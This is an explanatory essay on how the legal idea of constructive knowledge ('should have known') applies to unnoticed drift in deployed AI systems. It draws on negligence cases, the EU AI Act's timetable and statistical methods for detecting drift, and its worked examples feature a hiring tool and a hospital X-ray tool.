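# Constructive knowledge and who should notice when an AI system drifts

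## Constructive knowledge, drift and the four parties

Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a party as knowing, even if it did not, because reasonable care would have revealed it. Lawyers shorten this to "should have known". The idea often arises in disputes over unsafe premises. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI system can behave differently a year after its release even though the organisation using it has changed nothing.

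Suppose an employer buys a tool that reads job applications and rejects the weakest. It works well for a year. Then the supplier replaces the language model inside the tool but keeps the product name, and the tool begins rejecting good applicants. The employer doesn't compare this month's rejections with last year's, and the supplier doesn't check how the new model treats this employer's applicants. Neither company knows about the problem until a rejected candidate complains four months later. Whether either should have known earlier depends on what each could have seen and how hard it would have been to check.

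### Knowing, and failing to know

Actual knowledge is the easy case. *Merriam-Webster's Dictionary of Law* (1996), under *Knowledge*, defines it as "direct and clear awareness" of a fact. The online magazine AMU Edge gives the example of a zoo owner who sees the tiger outside its cage, or hears about it from a customer, and so has actual notice that it is out.

Constructive knowledge is what a person using ordinary care would know. Suppose the tiger in the same zoo has been out since dawn and the keepers skipped their morning round. The owner does not know this, but a court may well treat the owner as knowing. The South Carolina Bar's *§ 31-23 Premises Liability* (2016), a model jury instruction, requires the dangerous condition to have existed long enough that a party taking reasonable care should have discovered it. If the tiger had been out for only thirty seconds, that requirement would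 probably not be met.

Recklessness requires more awareness than that. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The zoo owner who knows that the latch is failing and opens to the public anyway is reckless. A person is negligent under the same code if they should be aware of such a risk, even if they are not. Constructive knowledge therefore belongs with negligence, since both judge a party by what a careful person would have noticed.

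Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, reproduced on FindLaw), a party is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, using a model sold abroad that had no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not mention the copying. The Court held that a jury could treat this as knowledge of the patent.

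The patent rule in that case required knowledge, so "should have known" would not have been enough. The Court also rejected the lower court's looser test of deliberate indifference to a known risk. Constructive knowledge counts only where the applicable legal rule accepts it, which courts decide using their own tests. The dictionary also gives a second sense of actual knowledge, awareness of information that would lead a reasonable person to inquire further, which is close to constructive knowledge.

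The employer with the screening tool could be in any of these positions. A manager who has read a report on the wrongful rejections has actual knowledge. One who knows that a new model can upset the rankings, but skips the check to save a week, is closer to reckless. One who strongly suspects a problem and cancels the quarterly review so that nobody can confirm it is wilfully blind. A manager who never thought about it has constructive knowledge, which is probably the most common case.

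### What changes in a deployed system

Drift is a change in how a deployed AI system behaves or performs, whether or not anyone intended it. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 sources, that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while the quality of its predictions falls.

Sometimes the input data change while the model stays the same. Applicants start drafting their CVs with chatbots, for example, or a new professional certificate appears that was not in the training data. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) gives the words "Ebola" and "Zika" as examples of vocabulary that can enter a language after a system's release.

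The relation between inputs and right answers can also shift, which practitioners often call concept drift. The CVs look the same as before, but the employer's clerks now spend their days on the telephone instead of filing, so the experience that used to predict a good hire no longer does. Someone who inspected only the incoming applications would not notice the change.

Other changes happen on the developer's side. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and a developer can alter them by training the model further, or by quantization, which means storing them at lower precision to save computing cost. A good deal of software surrounds the weights as well, and Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, list what developers can revise there:

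- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with each request
- classifiers, which filter what goes in or comes out
- routing, which decides which model handles a request
- retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to draw on
- tools, the outside programs that the model can call

Abraham and Bucknall argue that many post-release changes occur in these surrounding parts, while governance rules apply mostly to the model itself. The tools can also change independently. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) is a census of servers that offer tools to AI systems through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, about 41 per cent had at least one change that altered the meaning or the destination but left every identifier the same.

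An organisation that rents a model over the internet can usefully ask whether the name still refers to the same model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) uses this distinction to separate version drift from product drift. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it is delivered, for instance through new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces the model behind the name, redirects requests to another model, or retires it.

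Facchini's own experiment contains both version drift and product drift. It asked language models, acting as a venture capital fund, how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. One OpenAI model, called by the same dated name and with identical prompts in September 2025 and September 2026, favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the premium was only about four fifths as large the second time. Facchini reads this as version drift, but calls that an interpretation because nobody outside the company can see which mechanism caused the change. The product drift is better documented. From 8 October 2026, Google routed requests for one of its Gemini models to a newer one. Some cases could plausibly count as either kind, such as a quantized copy of the same model served under the same name.

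Product drift can happen with or without public notice. A silent update is a change that materially affects behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose for a named version and date. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" available since May 2024 while moving the model behind it through several versions, and Abraham and Bucknall found an entry in the company's public changelog recording one of these upgrades. A customer who never reads changelogs will be just as surprised by a disclosed change as by a silent one, though a court might be less sympathetic.

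Misuse is a different problem from drift. The system may behave exactly as it did at release, and the problem is how someone uses it. For example, a manager might feed staff records into the applicant-screening tool to decide whom to dismiss. *Article 3* of the European Union's 2024 AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Comparing the model with an earlier version would not reveal the manager's misuse, but a record of who submitted what might. Drift and misuse can also occur together, as when a developer loosens a filter and people discover what the system will now do for them.

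### Who controls what, and who can see it

The developer builds or supplies the model or system. It controls the weights, the surrounding software and the retirement date, and it knows when it changed them. It can also see patterns across many customers if it collects the data. But it usually does not learn how the system's decisions turned out. The supplier of the screening tool, for example, does not know that a rejected applicant went on to do very well at a competitor.

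A tool often has more than one developer. Its supplier may rent a language model from another company. The supplier then decides how the tool uses the model but not when the model changes, so a change may surprise the supplier as much as the customer.

The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, here the employer. It decides which task to give the tool, where to set the cut-off and whether a person reviews the rejections. It sees the applicants, the complaints and the people it hires. It can see little of the model itself, because outsiders cannot inspect the system prompts that developers run in production, and Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine developers they studied disclosed in its responses how it had routed a request. An organisation that runs a model on its own servers is much better placed, because it decides when the model changes.

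An auditor, who must be someone other than the system's maker, tests the system against a standard and reports the result. The auditor chooses the test and sees how the system answers it at the time. With a rented model, the result covers only the model available under a given name on that date, and the developer can change the model behind that name a week later.

Users operate the system or receive its output, so the recruiter who reads the shortlist and the applicant who is rejected are both users. Recruiters can decide how far to rely on a ranking, and over some months they might notice that the shortlists have become strange. An applicant sees only one decision, which is very little to infer a pattern from.

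One firm can hold two of these roles. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model and uses it on its own customers is both developer and deployer, so it cannot claim that the other party withheld information. Facchini observes that much of the writing on AI monitoring assumes an organisation like this bank, where whoever monitors the system can also change it. When a firm rents its model, the party responsible for monitoring neither makes the changes nor sees them happen.

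### The AI Act's roles and its dates

The EU's AI Act calls the developer a provider. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or commissions one, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Putting into service includes supply "for own use", so the bank above is both a provider and a deployer. A deployer is anyone using an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A job-seeker who uses a chatbot at home to improve a CV is therefore not a deployer. The Act's other operators are importers, distributors, product manufacturers and authorised representatives. Neither auditors nor users are on the list of operators as such.

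The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk if its use is listed in *Annex III*, which covers eight areas that include education, employment, credit, policing and migration. Lawyers call these stand-alone systems. A system can also qualify if it is a safety component in a product, such as a medical device, that already falls under EU safety law and needs a third party's assessment.

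The screening tool is on the list because Annex III includes systems intended to "analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission, on the *Employment* page of its help desk for the Act, treats a tool that ranks CVs as high-risk even where recruiters may override the ranking, since the scores remain a primary input to the decision. A tool that only schedules interviews is not high-risk, because it performs a narrow procedural task. As the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes, being used in a listed sector does not by itself make a system high-risk.

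These duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those inside regulated products. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, therefore moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products.

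As of December 2026, the EU has enacted the high-risk duties, but they do not yet apply. These include record-keeping, human oversight and the deployer's duty to monitor. In practice, post-market monitoring, the provider's continuing review of how its product performs in use, does not yet apply either. The new regulation did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the post-market rules, but those rules concern high-risk systems, and it did postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk.

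The law firm Cooley lists other parts of the Act that already apply: the bans on certain practices (since February 2025), the duties for general-purpose models (since August 2025) and the transparency rules for new systems (since August 2026). Ordinary negligence law does not depend on this timetable.

Drift also affects who will come under the high-risk rules. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply stays outside them until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An employer's screening tool sold before December 2027 could remain exempt for years, then lose the exemption because the supplier redesigned it. Replacing the whole language model would probably count as a significant change. It is less clear whether rewriting the system prompt would, even though it might change who gets rejected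 just as much.

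## How courts decide that a party should have known

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so a dispute about drift that nobody noticed is more likely to be decided under older law, especially negligence. In negligence cases, judges decide what a party should have noticed by considering whose standard of care applies, what signs were present, whether the party had a duty to check for problems, how long the problem had lasted, and how much money and effort checking would have taken.

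Most of the leading cases are American. American judges also rely on the Restatements, which are summaries of judge-made law written by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, professors and practising lawyers. A Restatement binds a court only if that court has adopted it.

### Whose standard applies

In 1837 English judges heard *Vaughan v. Menlove*, about a man whose haystack caught fire by itself and burned a neighbour's property. According to Open Casebook's *VII. Negligence*, a chapter of an online law textbook, when the neighbour warned him of the danger, he replied that "he would chance it". His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement. The judges asked instead what a person of ordinary prudence would have done.

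Under section 289 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a person must recognise a risk if a reasonable person would, using a reasonable person's attention, memory, knowledge and judgement. Someone with superior knowledge must use that as well, but a novice is still held to the ordinary standard. Section 290 requires everyone to know at least what is common knowledge in their community at the time about how people, animals and things behave, as well as the laws and customs likely to affect how others act. An employer in 2022 could perhaps have said that hardly anyone knew a supplier might replace the model behind a product name, but that would be harder to say in 2026.

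*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) applies the reasonable-care standard to people who build AI. An unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert would both have to know the techniques that a prudent AI modeller knows, though neither would have to adopt research that practitioners do not yet use. Following industry practice would not be a complete defence, since a whole industry can be careless.

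Choi thinks customary care may suit AI better than reasonable care while methods are changing so fast. Courts apply customary care to doctors, who are liable only if they depart from established practice, which can include the practice of a minority school. If most developers never check how an update affects individual customers, a developer who doesn't check either would probably not be liable for drift under customary care. A jury applying reasonable care could still find that developer negligent.

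### Signs, and the duty to look

Section 12 of the same Restatement distinguishes "reason to know" from "should know." A person has "reason to know" a fact if they already hold information from which a reasonable person would infer it, or would act as if it were true. A person "should know" a fact if a reasonable person would have found it out while carrying out a duty to someone else. The "should know" standard can therefore require a party to look for information it doesn't already have.

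In cases about unsafe buildings, liability can depend on whether there was a duty to inspect. Under the traditional rule, a householder who knows or has reason to know that a stair is loose must warn a dinner guest, but need not inspect the stairs before the guest arrives. A shopkeeper must inspect the premises for customers. So if the loose stair gave no sign of trouble, the householder is not liable, but the shopkeeper may be. Some states have since moved to a single standard of care for both.

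Other areas of law use different tests. Under New York's commercial code, whether a person had "reason to know" depends on the facts they knew at the time (New York State Senate, *Notice; Knowledge*, 2014). In *Zdunek v. Thomas*, a 1934 Wisconsin case, the court quoted a broader definition from the *Restatement of Contracts* that covers anyone whose information would lead a careful person to find out more.

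If three recruiters have emailed their manager to say that the shortlists from the employer's applicant-screening tool have become strange, the employer has reason to know that something is wrong. If nobody has reported a problem, the case depends on whether the employer had a duty to check. That duty can come from a statute, a contract, or the general obligation not to expose others to unreasonable risk, which Choi says modern courts read very broadly.

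*Should have known*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, argues that a person should have known something when others legitimately expected them to know it, even if they could not have known it from the evidence they had at the time. For example, a night nurse who skips a round has no evidence that a patient is getting worse, but the patient's family was entitled to expect the round.

### How long the condition had lasted

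Even a careful party needs time to find a problem, and the clearest cases of this are about people who slipped. In *Goddard v. Boston & Maine Railroad* (1901), a man slipped on a banana skin as passengers were leaving a train. Chief Justice Holmes of Massachusetts ruled against him because one of those passengers might have dropped the skin within the previous minute.

Ten years later the same court decided for Helen Anjou, who received $1,250 after slipping on a banana peel on a station platform. Witnesses described the peel as black, flattened and gritty, without "a particle of yellow". Justice Rugg, in *Anjou v. Boston Elevated Railway Co* (1911), reasoned that a jury could infer from the peel's condition that it had been there for a considerable time. The railway always had an employee at the station whose duties included removing such hazards.

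A blackened banana peel did not always prove that a railway should have known about it. In *Mascary v. Boston Elevated Railway Co* (1927), a witness called the peel dry and "black as tar", but Rugg, by then chief justice, ruled for the railway. He wrote that a stranger might have dropped it a moment earlier. This was possible because a peel can turn black before it is dropped. He also wrote that *Anjou* had involved additional factors. He did not list them, but one was probably the employee whose job included looking.

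California's Supreme Court later considered a case with no such trace. Richard Ortega slipped on a puddle of milk in a Kmart store and tore ligaments in his knee. He had not noticed whether the milk was warm or smelled. Kmart kept no written inspection records. Its former manager testified that an employee usually walked the aisle every 15 to 30 minutes. But he admitted that the milk could have been there for two hours and that management would not have known whether anyone had inspected the aisle that day. A jury awarded Ortega $47,200.

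Justice Chin, writing for a unanimous court in *Ortega v. Kmart Corp* (2001), upheld an injured customer's award against the store. The customer must prove that the hazard was there long enough for a careful owner to find it. If he shows that the store had not inspected within a reasonable time, the jury may infer that it was, but doesn't have to. A store that inspects reasonably is not in breach even if a customer gets hurt. The court set no fixed time between inspections, and a self-service grocery, where customers handle the goods, may have to inspect more often than other businesses.

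Kmart objected that this allowed liability without proof that an inspection would have made any difference. *Crying Over the Inferred Existence of Spilled Milk* (2013), a law review article, also calls the decision illogical, because a store's failure to inspect an aisle does not show how long milk had been on the floor. Chin also found a few decisions, from Florida, Georgia and Michigan, that refused the inference.

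Suppose a careful store would inspect every 30 minutes, and this store last inspected two hours before the fall. If the milk was equally likely to have landed at any moment since then, the chance that it had been there for more than 30 minutes is 90/120, or 75 per cent. That is enough in a civil case, where the plaintiff only has to show that something is more likely than not. If the last inspection was 40 minutes before the fall, the chance is only 10/40, or 25 per cent, which supports the critics' objection. In a busy aisle both figures are probably too high, because somebody would have slipped on an old puddle sooner.

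### From spilled milk to drift

These cases apply to AI fairly well at first. If a supplier replaces the model at nine o'clock and the tool wrongly rejects someone at ten past, the employer, like the railway in *Goddard*, could not have found out in time. If three months of dated complaints are in an inbox that somebody was supposed to read, the case looks like *Anjou*.

An employer who never tests the tool is in a position closest to Kmart's. If a careful employer would test every quarter and this one last tested a year ago, the same arithmetic gives a 75 per cent chance that the drift is more than three months old. Ortega's maintenance expert recommended that a store record who inspects, how often, and with what result, and an employer could keep the same records for a model. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, finds that courts in the early AI cases have examined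 how organisations design, control and manage their systems, without asking whether the AI itself did wrong. Courts taking that approach could easily consider evidence about inspection.

The analogy fails in some important ways, though. Unlike a puddle, drift may leave no visible trace, because each rejection letter looks normal and the problem appears only when someone compares this month's results with earlier ones. If nobody saved the earlier results and the supplier has withdrawn the old model, nobody can make that comparison. An employer, unlike a shop, therefore has to start collecting evidence before anything goes wrong.

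A spill also happens at a particular moment, but when jobs or applicants change slowly, the tool gets slightly worse every month and there may be no date on which it became dangerous. A court would have to decide how much worse is too much before it could ask how long the condition had lasted.

In the California cases about spills in shops, a stranger usually caused the spill. The knowledge requirement in those cases applies to hazards caused by wear and tear or by other people, and courts are generally stricter when the shop's own staff caused the hazard. A developer that replaces a model is like a clerk who drops a carton of milk, because it knows to the minute when the change happened. It may not know that the change hurts anyone, but it has good reason to check.

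Cases of deliberate misuse may be even harder for an injured person to prove. Earlier in 2001, the same California court had ruled against a delivery worker attacked by unidentified men at an apartment complex, because she could not prove that better security would have stopped them. Justice Kennard, concurring in *Ortega*, argued that the court should have allowed the inference in her case too. Without that inference, someone who blames a company for failing to catch a deliberate misuser may struggle to show that monitoring would have helped.

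### What looking would have cost

In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. The owner could have kept someone aboard, and in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether it should have. He compared three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). A party that leaves out a precaution is negligent if

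B < P × L.

To see how this works for monitoring, take a hospital whose AI tool picks out urgent chest X-rays. (The hospital is a better example than the employer here. As Choi notes, negligence law readily compensates bodily injury but often refuses claims for purely financial loss, so rejected applicants would more likely sue under discrimination law.) The numbers are invented:

- The hospital can check the tool by rerunning 200 old X-rays with known answers, which costs $1,000 each time.
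- In any year there is a 10 per cent chance of one harmful drift.
- Each month of drift delays treatment for two patients, at $30,000 each, so it costs $60,000.
- Without checks, the drift lasts four months before a doctor notices. With checks, it lasts for half the interval between them, on average, plus two weeks for the repair.

| Checks | Cost per year | Length of a drift | Expected harm per year |
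|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 4 months | $24,000 |
| Monthly | $12,000 | 1 month | $6,000 |
| Weekly | $52,000 | about 0.6 months | about $3,600 |

Monthly checks cost $12,000 and prevent $18,000 of expected harm, so the hospital should make them. Weekly checks would cost another $40,000 and prevent only about $2,400 more, so a hospital that checks monthly is not negligent for failing to check weekly. The comparison must count only the harm that the checks would prevent. Using the full $24,000 would overstate the case for monitoring, because some harm happens before any check can catch it.

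The result depends on the assumptions. If the 200 X-rays reveal only half of harmful drifts, monthly checks prevent $9,000 in expected losses and are no longer worth their $12,000 cost. But suppose the supplier announces that it is replacing the model, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the replacement is harmful. One extra check then costs $1,000 and prevents expected losses of at least 0.3 × $180,000, or $54,000. A warning sign justifies a more expensive search because it raises the probability of harm. *Contract Law and the Hand Formula* (O'Gorman, 2014) proposes using the formula in contract law to decide when someone has reason to know a fact.

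Courts seldom have figures like these, and Open Casebook's *VI. Negligence* asks students whether juries should hear the formula at all. A party may also have to guard against a harm that is very unlikely. In 1968, a federal appeals court held that the maker of a polio vaccine had to warn of a risk of about one in a million, and refused to treat the question as purely statistical. Hand's formula could give the same answer, though, because a printed warning costs very little.

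### What a manufacturer must find out

Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969, developed asbestosis and a related cancer, and died before his case came to trial. No manufacturer had warned him, and none had ever tested how its products affected the workers using them. In *Clarence Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), Judge Wisdom held manufacturers to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". A manufacturer must keep up with the science, and the law presumes that it knows what the science shows. It must also test and inspect its product in proportion to the danger, rather than wait for others to report a problem. The duty covers only dangers that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

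A 1945 survey in the evidence shows why expertise matters. It found only three cases of asbestosis among insulation workers in navy shipyards and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95 per cent of the men had done it for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. A layman might have found the survey reassuring, but an expert should have seen that it was too early for most cases to appear. A developer who tests an updated screening tool for one week in July could make the same mistake if the fault affects only the graduates who apply in September.

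Wisdom was concerned with what manufacturers knew, or should have known, when they sold the product. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) deals with what they learn later. A seller must warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would, which requires all of the following:

- The seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can assume that they don't know of the risk.
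- A warning can reach them effectively, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

A company that rents out a model will usually meet the conditions about reaching people, since its customers have accounts and email addresses. The condition about knowledge is harder. The drafters' commentary treats constant monitoring of products in the field as too burdensome for most sellers, with prescription drugs as the main exception. In practice, the duty mostly arises when new information reaches the seller. That makes more sense for a ladder, which the manufacturer never sees again, than for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, although the developer still won't see which patients got worse.

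Not all American states follow section 10. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* explains that New Jersey's statute covers dangers that a manufacturer "reasonably should discover" after the product leaves its control. Choi points out that courts may not treat AI as a product when teams keep running and changing it.

### Directors, and wilful blindness

A company's directors rarely see test results themselves. They depend on what managers report, so courts ask whether the directors tried to make sure that reports would reach them. The leading decision is *Caremark*, issued in 1996 by a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Shareholders had sued the directors of a healthcare company after prosecutors charged it over alleged payments to doctors for referrals, a matter that eventually cost the company about $250 million. The court wrote that directors must make a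 good-faith effort to see that the company has an adequate information and reporting system.

Directors can fail at this by having no reporting system. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued after Blue Bell's ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. They alleged that managers had received alarming reports about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about the subject. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream. An AI model's behaviour is probably just as central to a firm that sells only a screening tool, but probably not to a supermarket with a chatbot on its website.

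Directors can also have a reporting system and ignore its red flags. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed a shareholder suit against Boeing's directors to proceed. The shareholders alleged that the board treated the first 737 MAX crash as a public relations problem and did not investigate the aircraft's safety. A software board would be in a similar position if it received a report that an update had doubled the error rate for one group of patients and moved on without investigating.

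In both situations the shareholders must show bad faith, which is much harder than showing that a careful director would have known. Petrin notes that Delaware places oversight under the duty of loyalty, and that directors' duties concerning AI are still unsettled. A board that sets up sensible reporting and still misses an AI system's drift is therefore unlikely to be liable, even if the company is. Petrin also notes that some US courts combine what several employees know and treat it as the company's knowledge. Whether a company also knows the contents of stored data that no one has read is a separate question.

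In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Kmart's managers did not know whether anyone had inspected the aisle, but nobody suggested that they believed there was milk on the floor and stayed away on purpose. A manager who cancels the checks on an AI tool to avoid confirming a strong suspicion that it has drifted could be liable even under a rule that requires actual knowledge, whereas one who merely forgot to schedule them could not.

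### Does hindsight make every drift look obvious?

Defendants can fairly object that a jury sees only the metric that turned out to matter. An analyst can plot the tool's rejection rate after a complaint and point to the day it jumped, but before the complaint that rate was one of hundreds of lines on a dashboard, many of which had jumped for harmless reasons.

A 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gives good evidence that knowing the outcome affects judgments of negligence. They asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost, but most of those who learned that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not paying.

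Courts must judge a party's decision by what the party could have known when making it. In *Hays v. Place*, an Illinois case from 1953, the court quoted the rule that a reasonable person takes precautions according to "what appears likely in the known course of events". Holmes had argued in *The Common Law*, in a passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, that the basis of liability is easiest to find by setting aside how events turned out.

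Justice Schreiber applied this to a long series of warning signs in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's teeth were grey because she had taken Declomycin, a tetracycline antibiotic, as a small child between 1960 and 1963. Her expert said the manufacturer should have started investigating in 1956, when a study found that tetracycline built up in the bones and teeth of mice. A 1959 article reported dark staining in 40 of 50 children who took massive doses for cystic fibrosis.

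The manufacturer's expert replied that the early human evidence concerned only such massive doses, and that permanent teeth take years to come through. On one reading of his testimony, the link between the drug and stained teeth could be seen only in hindsight. The company proposed a warning for all its tetracyclines in November 1962, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) left Declomycin out for lack of evidence. Eight doctors complained about stained teeth in 1963, and the warning on Declomycin appeared that December.

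Schreiber held that drug manufacturers must warn of dangers they should have known about from reasonably obtainable information, and the court sent the case back to the lower court. In such a case, it helps to ask when the manufacturer should have known. The manufacturer had a study of mice in 1956 and complaints about this drug by 1963. It also had reason to investigate before those complaints arrived, because other tetracyclines had caused staining. A developer that finds a fault in one model has a similar reason to test other models that share its training data.

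In *Beshada* (1982), an asbestos case, New Jersey's Supreme Court held manufacturers liable even for hazards that nobody could have discovered at the time. According to New Jersey Courts, the state's judiciary, people thought this went too far, and ELR's *Feldman v. Lederle Labs* (1984) records that the court then limited *Beshada* to its own facts. *Feldman* still helps the injured person in strict liability cases about warnings. As quoted in New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40D-4*, it requires the manufacturer to prove that the information was not reasonably available. In *Ortega*, by contrast, the customer had to prove that the milk had been there long enough. For drift, placing the burden of proof on the developer seems sensible when it holds most of the records.

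Telling jurors to forget the outcome may not work well, since they still know it. The rule in *Ortega* offers firmer protection, because a store that inspects at reasonable intervals is not in breach even when someone falls. A hospital could likewise write down in January that it will test the X-ray tool every month and investigate if it misses more than three extra urgent cases out of 200. If a patient is harmed in June by drift that caused only two extra misses, the jury can ask whether the January plan was reasonable. The hospital would have a much weaker defence if the May test had shown nine extra misses.

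## How drift is detected and how long detection takes

The hospital that planned in January to rerun 200 old X-rays every month had designed a small monitoring pipeline. A pipeline can be a spreadsheet or an expensive piece of software, but the steps are much the same:

1. Fix a baseline. The hospital records how many urgent cases the tool misses among the 200 while it is working well.
2. Collect a sample. In May a technician runs the same X-rays through the tool again.
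3. Compute a statistic, here the number of extra misses.
4. Compare it with a threshold. The January plan tolerates three extra misses.
5. Raise an alarm. A fourth extra miss sends an email to a named radiologist.
6. Investigate. The radiologist works out what changed and whether to stop using the tool.

Naveed and colleagues found that software now handles much of the middle steps of this process, while people still do most of the work of setting up monitors, investigating alarms and responding to them.

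The baseline has to include ordinary variation, because many AI systems answer the same question differently on different days. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put about 1,500 opinion-survey questions to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and found that 27 per cent of the answers changed between versions. They also ran each version twice, and found that 2.8 per cent of answers differed between runs of the older version and 7 per cent between runs of the newer one. Without those repeat runs, they could not have told whether the 27 per cent was more than ordinary variation.

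### Comparing the inputs

The quickest tests look only at the data coming in. A common statistic is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far today's mix of cases has moved from the baseline mix:

D = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of category i in the baseline and pᵢ is its share now. Suppose 60 per cent of the employer's applicants used to have a degree, 30 per cent a vocational certificate and 10 per cent neither, and this month the shares are 50, 30 and 20. Then D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(1) + 0.2 × ln(2), which is about 0.047. If the mix had not changed, D would be zero.

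Whether a D of 0.047 is large depends on the number of applicants. With 1,000 applicants this month and a large baseline, D would exceed 0.003 by chance only about one time in twenty, so the mix has clearly changed. With 50 applicants, D would exceed 0.06 by chance just as often, so the employer can conclude very little from 0.047.

Input tests are fast because nobody has to judge whether the system's answers were right. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*. They describe a cybersecurity system that detected drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. They also describe experiments in which KL divergence gave an early sign of change, while another measure, energy distance, built up steadier evidence of lasting deterioration. They conclude that an organisation should choose a measure that suits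 its system.

None of these tests would detect the employer's main problem, though. If the supplier replaces the model while the same kinds of people keep applying, D stays near zero no matter how many good applicants the tool rejects.

### Checking the outputs

The employer can also watch what the tool produces, such as the share of applicants it rejects or the scores it gives. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, propose a measure for comparing two groups of people. They sort each group's scores from lowest to highest, divide them into bins of equal size, and for each bin b compute

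QDD = (mean score of group 1 in bin b) − (mean score of group 2 in bin b)

QDD stands for quantile demographic disparity. If the top tenth of women average 81 points and the top tenth of men average 88, the gap in that bin is −7. A gap that widens from month to month is a reason to investigate, even before anyone knows which applicants would have done the job well.

To count wrongful rejections, the employer needs to know the right answers. Ghosh and colleagues point out that these may not be available while a system is running, and that drift can make old answers unreliable. For rejected applicants the employer never gets them at all, because it never sees those people work. The practical substitute is for recruiters to reread a random sample of rejections and mark the ones they think were wrong. The employer can then test whether the error rate has risen:

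z = (r₂ − r₁) / √[r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the error rates in the old and new samples, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases. If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

### When should the employer have known?

Suppose 2 per cent of the tool's rejections are wrong, and the rate rises to 4 per cent on 1 March, when the supplier replaces the model. The employer tests at the 5 per cent level, so when nothing has changed it gets a false alarm in one comparison out of twenty. It also wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of catching the rise. The number of cases that recruiters must review in each period is

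n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power, while p₁ and p₂ are the true error rates. This gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 cases before the change and another 1,140 after it. The same formula gives very different answers for other changes:

| Wrongful rejections rise from 2% to | Reviewed cases per period | At 50 a day | At 500 a day |
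|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | about 13,800 | 276 days | 28 days |
| 3% | about 3,800 | 76 days | 8 days |
| 4% | about 1,140 | 23 days | 2 to 3 days |
| 10% | about 130 | 3 days | less than a day |

An employer that reviews 50 rejections a day would therefore have enough evidence around 23 March. With a week to investigate, it should have known by the end of the month, about three months before the complaint that alerted the employer in the opening example.

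A court shouldn't treat 23 March as exact. Even a careful employer has a one in five chance of missing the rise in its first comparison. If it repeats the comparison with a fresh batch, the chance of missing it both times is below one in ten, so mid-April is a safer date. If the change falls in the middle of a batch, that batch would mix old and new decisions and have only about a one in three chance of setting off the alarm. But an employer with years of earlier reviews already knows the old rate well and would need only about 500 new cases, or ten days.

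The date also depends on how many cases a careful employer would review, which is a legal question. If each review takes five minutes, reviewing 50 cases a day takes about four hours of a recruiter's time, and reviewing 500 would occupy five or six recruiters full-time. Under Judge Hand's formula, a large company would probably have to review 50 a day but would rarely have to review 500. A small company that rejects ten people a day would need 114 days to detect the drift even if it reviewed every rejection. It would do better to rely on a supplier that can pool results from many customers.

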